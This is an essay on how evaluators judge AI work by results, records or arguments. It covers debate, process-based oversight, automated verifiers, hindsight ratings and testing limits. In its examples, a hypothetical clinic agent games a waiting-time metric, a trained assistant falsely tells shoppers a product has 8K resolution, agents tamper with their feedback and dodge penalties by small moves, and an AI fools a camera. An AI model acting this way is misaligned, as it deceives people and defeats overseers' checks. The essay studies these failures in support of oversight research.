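# Judging AI by results alone: what evaluators lose by not hearing its arguments

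## Judging an AI by its results, its record or its arguments

A person or another AI model judges an AI system's work by accepting it, rejecting it or giving it a score. Some judges look only at the results. Others also read the record of how the AI did the work, or hear its arguments for approving it. The choice of what to look at affects which faults a judge can find and which tricks can fool it, and it matters most when the AI is more capable than the judge.

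An AI's work is judged both in training and in use. During training, the verdict becomes a reward, and the training procedure makes highly scored behaviour more likely. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that developers rely heavily on labels from human experts or ratings from language models for work that no program can test, such as creative writing or the design of experiments. Approving a flawed answer does more harm than rejecting a good one, because approval teaches the model that the flaw is acceptable, while rejection only withholds a reward. In use, the verdict determines whether code ships or a refund stands. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a common way of judging agents, which are AI systems that act by calling software tools over many steps. A model reads only the user's request and the agent's final reply,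 then decides whether the agent handled the case well.

The judge may be weaker than the AI because the work is too hard for the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by difficulty. People can demonstrate the easiest ones. They can't perform others, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot, but can recognise when they go well. On still harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw "too subtle for the human to detect". Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight, and they recreate the gap in ability between judge and AI in experiments. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the judging model could solve 12.5% of a set of abstract reasoning puzzles on its own, and the model it judged could solve 62.5%.

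A judge can also run out of time. An engineer who could find a given bug in an afternoon is a weak judge if she has four minutes. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They expect the volume of work to threaten human oversight long before the work passes beyond expert understanding, and they quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human review has become the bottleneck there.

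### Result, record and argument

In a hypothetical case, a clinic asks an AI agent to redesign its appointment system so that patients wait less. Three months later, the average wait has dropped from nineteen days to eleven. The agent achieved this with a new booking rule that releases a long appointment only after the patient has uploaded a full set of specialists' letters. Patients with complex needs require long appointments but rarely manage the upload, so the clinic has in effect stopped booking them. The average counts only people who got an appointment, so leaving these patients out lowers it.

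The *result* is the answer, end state or measured consequences that the AI's work produces. Here it is the new booking system and the shorter average wait. An agent's description of a result is separate from the result itself. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Even the "outcome judge" in Mohammadi's experiments reads the agent's reply and not the end state, so it would fail to notice a missing reservation that a database check would catch.

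The *record* is the log of what the AI did and observed while producing the result. In the clinic example, it would contain the agent's queries to the patient database, its edit to the booking rule, and perhaps a trial run in which long appointments fell almost to zero. Some faults appear only in the record. Mohammadi notes that if a customer-service agent refunds the correct amount but skips the required eligibility check, its reply is the same as after a proper refund. A *silent fault* is a fault of this kind, in how the AI did the work, that leaves the required end state intact.

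An *argument* is text, written by the AI or an opposing AI, that gives reasons for or against accepting the work. The clinic's agent might send the manager a memo explaining that better-prepared visits run to time and free up capacity. She can take the memo as *testimony* and believe it because the agent said so, or she can use it for *verification* and check each claim herself. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) builds its theory on verification. In its example, a model tells an organiser that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails the check with probability at least 1/J, however persuasive the model is. Asking the model for clarification may guide later checks, but the theory does not count the answer as evidence.

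Enough passed checks can *certify* a piece of work, which means establishing to a stated standard of confidence that it meets its requirements. Zhang and colleagues' standard is that the review accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. The requirements matter as much as these probabilities. The clinic's manager may be able to certify from her figures that the average wait fell, but not that the clinic still treats everyone who needs it, a requirement so obvious that nobody wrote it down.

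### Where a chain of thought belongs

Many models write out their reasoning as they work. This *chain of thought* may not be addressed to a judge, and it is hard to classify as either record or argument. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) separates chains that help compute the answer from chains that rationalise an answer the model has already reached. The first kind belongs with the record, while the second is closer to an argument, even if nobody asked for one.

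Training strongly affects which of these a judge gets. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) observe in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when someone merely prompts an ordinary model to think aloud, its chain of thought is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else it writes. Reasoning models are different because developers train them to think at length and mostly reward the final answer. They use their chain as working memory. In the transformer architecture behind nearly all leading systems, a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text at some point. Even so, the text may leave out some of the reasoning that matters, and a reader may not be able to understand it.

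Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much a model's written steps constrain its answer. They took correct chains of reasoning, corrupted one step, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B, a small model, went on to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. On easy problems, then, the answer mostly didn't depend on the written steps. But which problems are easy depends on the model. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found that most of the models it covered had to write out their working for multi-digit multiplication, but Claude Opus 4.8 barely needed to. A model that writes out reasoning it could have done silently might stop doing so if developers trained it against a monitor that reads the chain. Written reasoning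 may therefore be a less reliable record of how a strong model reached its answer than of how a weak one did.

### Shutting out arguments is not shutting out the record

People often confuse two restrictions on a judge. An *outcome-only judge* sees the task and the result, but not the record or any argument. An *insulated judge* is deliberately kept from the AI's attempts to persuade, but may still read the whole record. For example, the clinic's manager could refuse to read the agent's memo and still spend a day reading the logs. People who say that an evaluator should "judge by results" often want only protection from persuasion, but they give up the logs as well as the memo without deciding to.

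An experiment on clinical agents separates the effect of showing judges an agent's record from the effect of showing them its arguments, at least when those arguments are chains of thought. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, copied correct runs from a test server of patient records and planted one clinical error in each copy, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six judge models then examined the originals and the copies. In the most limited condition, they saw only the task and the final answer. Further conditions added, in turn, the agent's calls to the records system, the system's responses and the agent's reasoning. Ghafouri scored the judges by how much more often they flagged a faulty copy than its correct original, so a judge that flags everything scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1.

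Showing judges the system's responses raised that score by 0.39, from poor to good. Also showing them the agent's reasoning brought no overall improvement and lowered detection of misreported clinical values by 0.18. I would not extend this finding to arguments in general.

 

The agents were not addressing a judge. Each faulty run was a copy of a correct one, so much of its reasoning came from correct work. An opponent looking for the error would have written something different.

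### Three ways of judging

Judging by results alone has no single inventor. Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, says this is how most people think of machine learning: the system tries things, and training strengthens whatever scored well. One good reason to judge this way is that agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers did not foresee, so Anthropic advises testers to grade what an agent produced and not the path it took. The same guide tells them to read transcripts before they trust a score. At the clinic, a judge who looks only at outcomes sees an eight-day improvement and approves. A count of appointments by type of patient would expose the problem. That count is also a measured result, but somebody has to think of asking for it. If the approval feeds back into training, the agent learns *reward hacking*, which is earning a high score in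 a way the designers would reject if they understood it.

In 2018 Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge who picks the winner. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. To win, the debater for Alaska tells the judge that a passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears only one AI, arguing for one answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate has helped human judges, while results for weaker AI judges are mixed. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using a scalable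 oversight protocol of this sort in production.

Ought made the case for *process-based oversight*, in which the judge rewards steps that look sensible in advance, whatever their results, in a 2022 post that credited most of the ideas to Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, and Jon Uesato. The post compares two ways of building an adviser for business decisions. One learns to make choices that look good in hindsight, and the other imitates choices that a well-equipped human supervisor endorses in foresight. Ought preferred foresight because the outcomes of long-range forecasts or policy decisions are expensive or impossible to collect, and because a system can't game an outcome measure if none is used. Under this approach, the clinic's manager would see the booking rule before it took effect. If she knows her patients, she may ask which of them will fail to upload those letters,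 but if she is in a hurry, she signs because the rule looks tidy. If she read the record later, she would see the same rule, but patients would already have gone without appointments, and she would know that waiting times had improved.

### Evidence and influence in the same text

In all of these arrangements, an argument is both evidence about the work and an influence on the judge. It can point to a fact that the judge would have missed, but a capable writer can also choose it for its effect. The judge cannot separate the two, because both come in the same words. Irving and colleagues discussed this difficulty in their own proposal under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" Honesty does not remove the difficulty either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that an exchange may verify the right claim and still leave the judge with an interpretation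 that a debater chose strategically.

Everything in the agent's memo to the clinic could be true. The average wait fell by eight days, and doctors have the letters in front of them during long visits. A manager who reads the memo will know more about the new system but be less likely to ask who is missing from it. An opposing AI that stood to gain from the memo's failure would write something shorter, telling her to count the long appointments before and after the change. She can do that in a minute without trusting the opponent, and she would also see from the count if the opponent had made the problem up.

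A manager who refuses to hear any argument can't be misled by the memo, but she also never receives the suggestion to count. She may still have the record, which includes the trial run somewhere among several thousand lines of queries and edits. Whether she finds it depends on how long she is willing to read and whether she already suspects what to look for.

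## How a judge is cut off from the AI's arguments

An AI can influence a judge by writing to her, by altering the instruments she reads or the mechanism that stores her score, and, over a longer period, by changing what she cares about. Designs for an insulated judge differ in which of these routes they block, what the judge can still see, and when she gives her verdict. Blocking one route often leaves the others open.

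### A program as the judge

Of the judges in common use, a program is the most completely cut off from the AI's arguments. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check of each response. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe two usual checks: comparing the response with a known solution, and running its code against tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds proof checking, database lookup, and wins and losses in games. In *Learning to Correct* (2026), the program checks a mathematics problem by extracting the model's final boxed expression, normalising it, comparing it with the known answer and returning 1 or 0. For a maze, it replays the model's moves and returns 1 only if they reach the goal without crossing a wall.

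Nothing the model writes outside the box can change such a verdict. DeepSeek wanted this protection for its reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company did not use neural reward models, which learn to score text, on reasoning tasks because large-scale training finds ways to hack them. A second reward checked only the format of the model's reasoning, which had to appear between set markers.

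A checker of this kind can still accept a wrong response, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. Moya and colleagues show how training can multiply these accepted errors. Suppose the checker accepts 60% of responses and 10% of those are wrong, so 54% of all responses are correct. After more training it accepts 80%, but 40% of those are wrong. The average reward has risen by a third, while the share of correct responses has fallen to 48%. In general, if p is the share of responses accepted and q is the share of those that are wrong, the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). It falls whenever p·(dq/dt) exceeds (1 − q)·(dp/dt), that is, when the loss from the growing share of errors outweighs the gain from more acceptances.

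The checker's verdicts don't depend on whether the answers it accepts are correct, so the training log looks the same whether all of them are correct or some are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can tell these two cases apart from the log alone. Because the extra information has to come from outside the checker, they propose a method in which someone who knows the right answer labels some of the accepted responses. The method then uses those labels to correct training. In their experiments, one of them with a language model, this reduced accepted errors and raised correctness.

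A program that scores only answers also can't tell a good reason from a bad one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested this on decisions made under written policies, which the researchers turned into code to score both the decisions and the reasons for them exactly. When a checker that scored only decisions had to choose between a faithful and an unfaithful explanation, it was wrong 50.4% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin.

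### People who judge after the fact

A person can judge finished work without hearing the AI's case for it, but she can rate only what she observes. Ramana Kumar described this problem in a comment on *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center. Someone who labels observations can't distinguish good states from bad states that look good. An AI that optimises for her labels may prefer the bad ones, because it is easier to control what she observes than everything else.

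Some faults become visible if the judge waits to see the results. In the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people typically rate a response as soon as they have read it. Their rating of advice therefore depends on how they expect it to turn out, and the AI's own words shape that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which delays the rating. The user acts on the advice, another model simulates the outcome, and the rater scores the conversation only after seeing that outcome. The simulating model's prompt can leave out the conversation, in which case the assistant's words can affect the outcome only by changing what the user buys.

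In the main experiments, an assistant advised a shopper on three products. The assistant could see every feature, but the shopper had to ask about them. True utility was 0 if the shopper bought nothing, −1 if the purchase failed to meet the shopper's stated requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A language model played the shopper during training. When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, the shopper's satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. One assistant trained this way told a shopper who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when none did. The assistant trained with hindsight said that none did.

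Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) | Trained on hindsight ratings (RLHS) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A judge who asked customers only right after the conversation would have found no real difference between the two assistants. RLHS only partly insulates the rater from the assistant's arguments, because she still remembers what it told her. The method works by adding a fact that the assistant's words could not affect. In the study with people, those who bought nothing also received no further information, so hindsight could not show when an assistant had talked someone out of a good purchase.

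### Judging a prediction, or an action not taken

A judge can also give her verdict in *foresight*, before the AI acts, rather than in *hindsight*, after she has lived through the consequences. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owner to operate. An AI considers many sequences of actions and predicts what the vault's camera would show after each. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out a sequence whose footage they like. The raters hear no argument for that sequence.

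Approving every action in advance would make the AI wait for a person at each step. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to get similar protection without the wait. At each step, the AI draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and sends the other to the supervisor to score. Training then makes the scored action more or less likely, depending on the score. If the action the AI carried out corrupts the scoring, the inflated score goes to the other, unrelated action, so on average training does not reinforce the tampering.

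To prove this, let k be the query, δ(k) the supervisor's honest approval of it, c the amount that tampering adds and π(k) the probability that the policy picks k. The update is proportional to (δ(k) + c)·∇log π(k). Because the AI drew k independently of the action that produced c, the part due to tampering averages to E[c]·E[∇log π(k)]. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always sum to one.

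Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent gathers apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. An agent trained by a standard method tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and earned an average return of 1.0 on the real task. Two agents with decoupled approval tampered in 12% and 6% of episodes and earned 11.9 and 13.7. Decoupling explains only part of the drop in tampering, since versions that optimised approval one step at a time, with no separate query, tampered in 26% and 18% of episodes. Punishing detected tampering failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered in 84% of episodes.

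The proof assumes that tampering shifts every score by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the supervisor's approval of actions of the same kind. Persuasion could easily work this way. If an AI convinces its supervisor that a certain booking rule is fair, she will score that rule higher whenever it comes up as a query. The supervisor must also judge actions whose effects she never sees. The experiments avoided this difficulty by using a trained network as the supervisor.

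### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, applied a similar separation to an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. For example, someone might ask it to forecast a company's profit next quarter. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the true figure and scores the forecast automatically. The rest of the time, the oracle receives no reward and shuts down before people read its answer. Manipulating readers gains it nothing, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads the answer. If the score is minus the squared error, the best answer is the expected profit given that nobody reads the forecast.

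*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same point in a diagram where the actual world no longer affects the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the world. An ordinary oracle is rewarded for forecasts that come true, so it has reason to prefer self-fulfilling ones. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that for questions about risks, people want self-defeating forecasts, because a good warning leads them to prevent the event.

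This safety makes published forecasts less accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When people could read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network learned to predict what profits would be if nobody read its forecasts, so its error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones.

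The design also needs questions whose answers a machine can score without help. For example, an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone actually tests the treatment whenever the system hides the oracle's answer. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after the system erases the first one's answer. The first oracle could anticipate this, and its best forecast would then be for a world in which people act on the second oracle's answer.

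### How results change the people who judge them

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of answers, which leaves no room for an argument. The oracle might name the company whose shares will do best next week. But some people who read the name buy the shares, and if their buying drives up the price, it helps make the answer correct. A judge who looks only at share prices will reward the oracle for this effect.

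In that case, the oracle's answer changes the market. Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which an advertisement changes the judge herself. A brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible picks a ten-second advertisement, and a woman watches it. Five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. When asked in hindsight, she approves of how things went and can find nothing wrong with her thinking. An AI that aims for her approval in hindsight has no reason to warn her about the advertisement, and some reason to show it to her.

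Before watching the advertisement, she would have judged differently. She could have seen any of many advertisements and had no strong preference among them. In almost all of the resulting futures, except the one where she saw this advertisement, she thinks a life of making paperclips would be bad. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest averaging her judgments over futures that look equally good to her in advance. She doesn't need to know how the manipulation works, or even that there was any. They also separate the person who evaluates a future from the people who live in it, so that an AI can't improve its score by making those people easier to please.

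The averaging would discard good influences together with bad ones. If a friend's sound argument changes her mind in one future and she never hears it in the others, the version of her who heard it is outvoted, just as the paperclip enthusiast was. Averaging can also fail when good judgment depends on unusual conditions. Christiano and colleagues imagine that most possible atmospheres slowly drive people mad, so averaging over atmospheres would make madness look like the proper outcome of careful thought. They would address this by favouring, by default, conditions like those people are adapted to. The method also requires the AI to answer questions about many futures that never happen, which they say may remain an open problem.

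Results can also influence the verdict without changing anyone's mind. If the clinic's manager surveyed her patients about the new booking rule, she would not hear from those the rule had shut out.

### When the judge cannot trust or understand what she sees

In *sensor tampering*, the judge keeps her values but sees something false, whereas the woman who watched the advertisement sees the world correctly but has new values. The SmartVault's AI might find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or makes the camera show the diamond after it is gone. People would rate the predicted footage as highly as if the plan kept the diamond safe. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than an AI finds ways around them. They also list stranger cases in which everything looks normal on film, such as one where actors play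 happy people.

To predict what a tampered camera will show, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues would therefore ask it whether the diamond is still there, which lets the AI communicate in words again after the design had ruled that out. Getting an honest answer is difficult because people can train the AI only on cases where they know the truth, and in those cases an honest answer is the same as the answer a person watching the footage would give. An AI that has learned to predict what people would believe passes this training too, and then reports a diamond whenever the footage would convince them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* counts 197 proposals for solving the problem and sorts the main types by the counterexamples to them.

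In a later response to the SmartVault proposal, Uesato pointed out that even honest footage may be no use to a judge who can't understand it. A future with unfamiliar technologies and institutions might look strange to people today whether it had gone well or badly. They would be tempted to rank futures by how content the inhabitants seem, or by the reports they write. In the extreme case, the judge sees only a report from inside the future she is judging. She still gives her verdict before that future happens, but it repeats the hindsight judgment of people the AI may have manipulated. Uesato concluded that the method needs much better foresight, perhaps with help from AI debate.

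Christiano agreed that realistic futures are too complicated for people today to judge, and that simply deferring to future people brings manipulation back, but he doubted that the necessary foresight had to be hard. In his proposal with Cotra and Xu, a person judges only the next 24 hours. She asks whether she will be fed and unharmed, and whether she would trust the person she will be tomorrow to make the next choice. That person then judges the following day. People in 2029, rather than people today, evaluate 2030, and people in 2028 have already checked that 2029 was going well. The AI keeps everyone safe and leaves the large decisions until people are wiser, so human judgment doesn't have to improve as fast as the AI does.

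Small errors could add up along such a chain. Christiano and colleagues accept that risk because people already take it, as everyone's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. They also admit that someone who checks on her next-day self can see that she has eaten, but may not notice that a clever acquaintance has begun to change her mind. The plan also depends on being able to wait. The clinic's manager can put off deciding what she ultimately values, but she has to accept or reject the booking rule this week.

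## What results alone can certify

For some tasks, a judge needs only the result. If an AI reports two factors of a 300-digit number, she can multiply them on her own computer and compare the product with the original. The check works regardless of how the AI found the factors or what it might say in their favour.

The multiplication settles whether one answer is correct. The judge often wants to know something broader, such as whether the AI will handle its next ten thousand cases as well as its last hundred. Each result is then only one trial, and she has to work out how confident a run of successes should make her.

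### Six conditions

To certify any work from its result, a judge needs a complete written requirement, a way to check the result against it, and a result that arrives before she has to decide. To certify a system that will keep working, she also needs enough independent trials that resemble real use, and any failures during those trials must cause no more harm than she can tolerate.

Requirements are often incomplete without anyone noticing. Suppose an AI draws up a school's timetable, and a program correctly confirms that no teacher or room has two classes at once. But the timetable gives a pupil with diabetes lunch at half past two. Nobody listed mealtimes as a requirement, because the deputy head who used to make the timetable always took care of them.

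Sometimes the requirement is clear but there is nothing to check. An AI might attribute an unsigned painting to a minor pupil of Rembrandt. The attribution is either right or wrong, but the museum may never find a document or a pigment that settles it. With a nuclear waste store, people can check whether it leaks, but most of that result will come thousands of years after someone has to approve the design.

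A large number of trials may not be independent. For example, an AI that picks shares may make 500 profitable recommendations in a year when nearly all shares rise. Its successes have a common cause, so they are closer to one trial than to 500.

Failures during the trials may also be too harmful to allow. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of an emergency shutdown system for a nuclear reactor, which acts only when something else has already gone wrong. Letting reactors overheat to measure the system's failure rate would be too dangerous. Engineers can simulate the emergencies, but then they need to know that the simulations are realistic.

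The conditions in which an AI system is tested can easily differ from those in which it will be used. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, publishes injury rates far below those of human drivers. Its figures up to March 2026 come from cities without significant snow, so they can't certify the cars for a winter in Minneapolis. As Littlewood and Strigini point out, software's reliability depends on its environment, and the same operating system can fail much more often at one site than at another.

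Testing can certify even less when the trainer is malicious. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such a trainer can hide a fault in a classifier that no feasible amount of testing will find.

### What a clean run of trials is worth

Suppose an AI fails each case independently with probability p. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound on p, the judge looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

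(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
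| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 trials without a failure. If a person needs ten minutes to grade each trial, the grading takes about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. If one trial fails, the same bound requires about 47,000 trials in total.

The 95% describes the method and not this particular AI. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in twenty. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to ask what an observer should believe about the future. For someone who starts out completely ignorant, they derive the probability that a system which has run for a time t₀ without failing will run for a further time t:

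t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 clean hours is therefore one half, and the chance of another 10,000 is one in eleven. People tend to use a system for much longer than they tested it, so a clean test is often weaker evidence than it seems.

The bound weakens further when trials are not independent, a common fault in testing. Suppose the 30,000 trials are 300 templates with 100 variants each, and the AI gets all the variants of a template right or all of them wrong. Then there are only 300 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

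A judge may also miss failures. If she notices only a fraction d of them, a clean run of n trials limits only the rate of failures she would have noticed, and the bound on the rate of all failures becomes 3/(nd). A judge who catches half of the failures therefore needs twice as many trials for the same bound. A judge who sees only outcomes won't notice a silent failure, such as a refund paid without the eligibility check, so d = 0 for such failures and no number of trials can bound their rate.

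### Why testing stops short of very high reliability

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is low enough for many purposes, but civil aviation requires a much lower one. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

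In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to confirm that such software is reliable only by feeding it inputs and checking its outputs. For a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the average time to failure is about ten billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure, which would give them a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

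The calculated testing time is shorter for systems that act rarely. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the wait for a first failure falls to 1.3 years. At one input a month, it falls to 16 days. Butler and Finelli add that testers also have to find out whether each answer was right, which often takes much longer than running the program. Testing may therefore provide more certainty about an AI whose answers a program can check instantly than about one whose answers a person has to read.

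Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made similar calculations for driverless cars. American drivers were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would need about 96 deaths, because (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would take even longer to reach 96 deaths.

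Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so four million miles without an injury would give a similar bound on the injury rate. A judge can therefore certify a system against common failures long before she can certify it against rare ones, which are usually the ones she fears most.

In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), RAND warned that it could be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until many of them were on the road. That is roughly what happened. IIHS, an American insurers' research institute, reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports a total of 271 million miles by late September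 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

Reaching 275 million miles does not by itself establish anything about deaths, because those miles had to be free of them. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together. Over its first 220.6 million miles, it had 94% fewer such crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, or about 3 where people would have had 50. Chance is very unlikely to explain this gap. But the company learned this by carrying passengers through traffic, which made them and the pedestrians and cyclists around them part of the trial.

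Whether that was acceptable depends on how well people already do the task. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, so even a car that nobody had fully certified could make the roads safer. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable machine may be an improvement if surgeons often fail. But when people do a task very reliably, an AI that takes it over has to be just as reliable, and tests may be unable to confirm that it is.

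### Ways around the limit

Testers can repair each fault as it appears and predict future reliability from the trend, but common faults show up first, leaving rarer and rarer ones behind. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one small program to the level that aviation requires and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find.

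Repairs can also introduce new faults. To be sure that a repair has made nothing worse, testers would have to run the repaired program for a long time without failure, repeating some of their earlier testing. The problem is at least as serious for a neural network, because retraining it to fix one kind of error can change its behaviour elsewhere.

Another remedy is to have several systems do the same task and take a majority vote. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could confirm the first figure and calculate the second, but the calculation depends on independence. Butler and Finelli report an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would allow. Some inputs are harder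 than others, so when one programmer's version fails on an input, another's is more likely to fail on it too. AI judges that learned from similar data probably also tend to fail on the same inputs. Confirming that two versions almost never fail together takes as much testing as confirming that one system almost never fails.

A developer's good track record helps less than people expect. If all n of its previous systems met the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will at (n + 1)/(n + 2), with no prior knowledge of the developer's success rate. Eight successes out of eight give 90%, which is a poor basis for certifying a flight control system. The formula also assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure that for software.

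In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock's calculations ignore everything about a car except its mileage. The researcher argues that nobody would develop such a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence before it drives, and that the useful question is how much confidence the driving adds. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that results are enough on their own. The writer concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. Littlewood and Strigini give an extreme case in which a judge can test a system for only 1,000 hours. If she wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, she essentially has to believe that before the test begins.

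She might have good grounds for such a belief. The design might be simple, or differ only slightly from one that has worked for years. But she learns these facts about how people built the system from its record or from someone's argument, and an outcome-only judge has no access to them. There is the same tension in *IEC 61508*, the international standard for safety-related electronics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

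### A proof checker cannot be persuaded

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39. At n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The first forty results were consistent with a rule that always holds, but trials can only put an upper limit on how often a rule fails, so a judge needs a proof to certify that it never does.

A proof is an argument. Ordinarily a reader has to follow its reasons for accepting a claim, and fluent writing can hide a gap in them. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, removes this danger. A human or AI author writes the statement and every step of the proof in Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before, however confidently the argument is phrased. Because the judge reads only the statement and the program's verdict, an AI can submit an argument of any length without gaining any influence over the judge.

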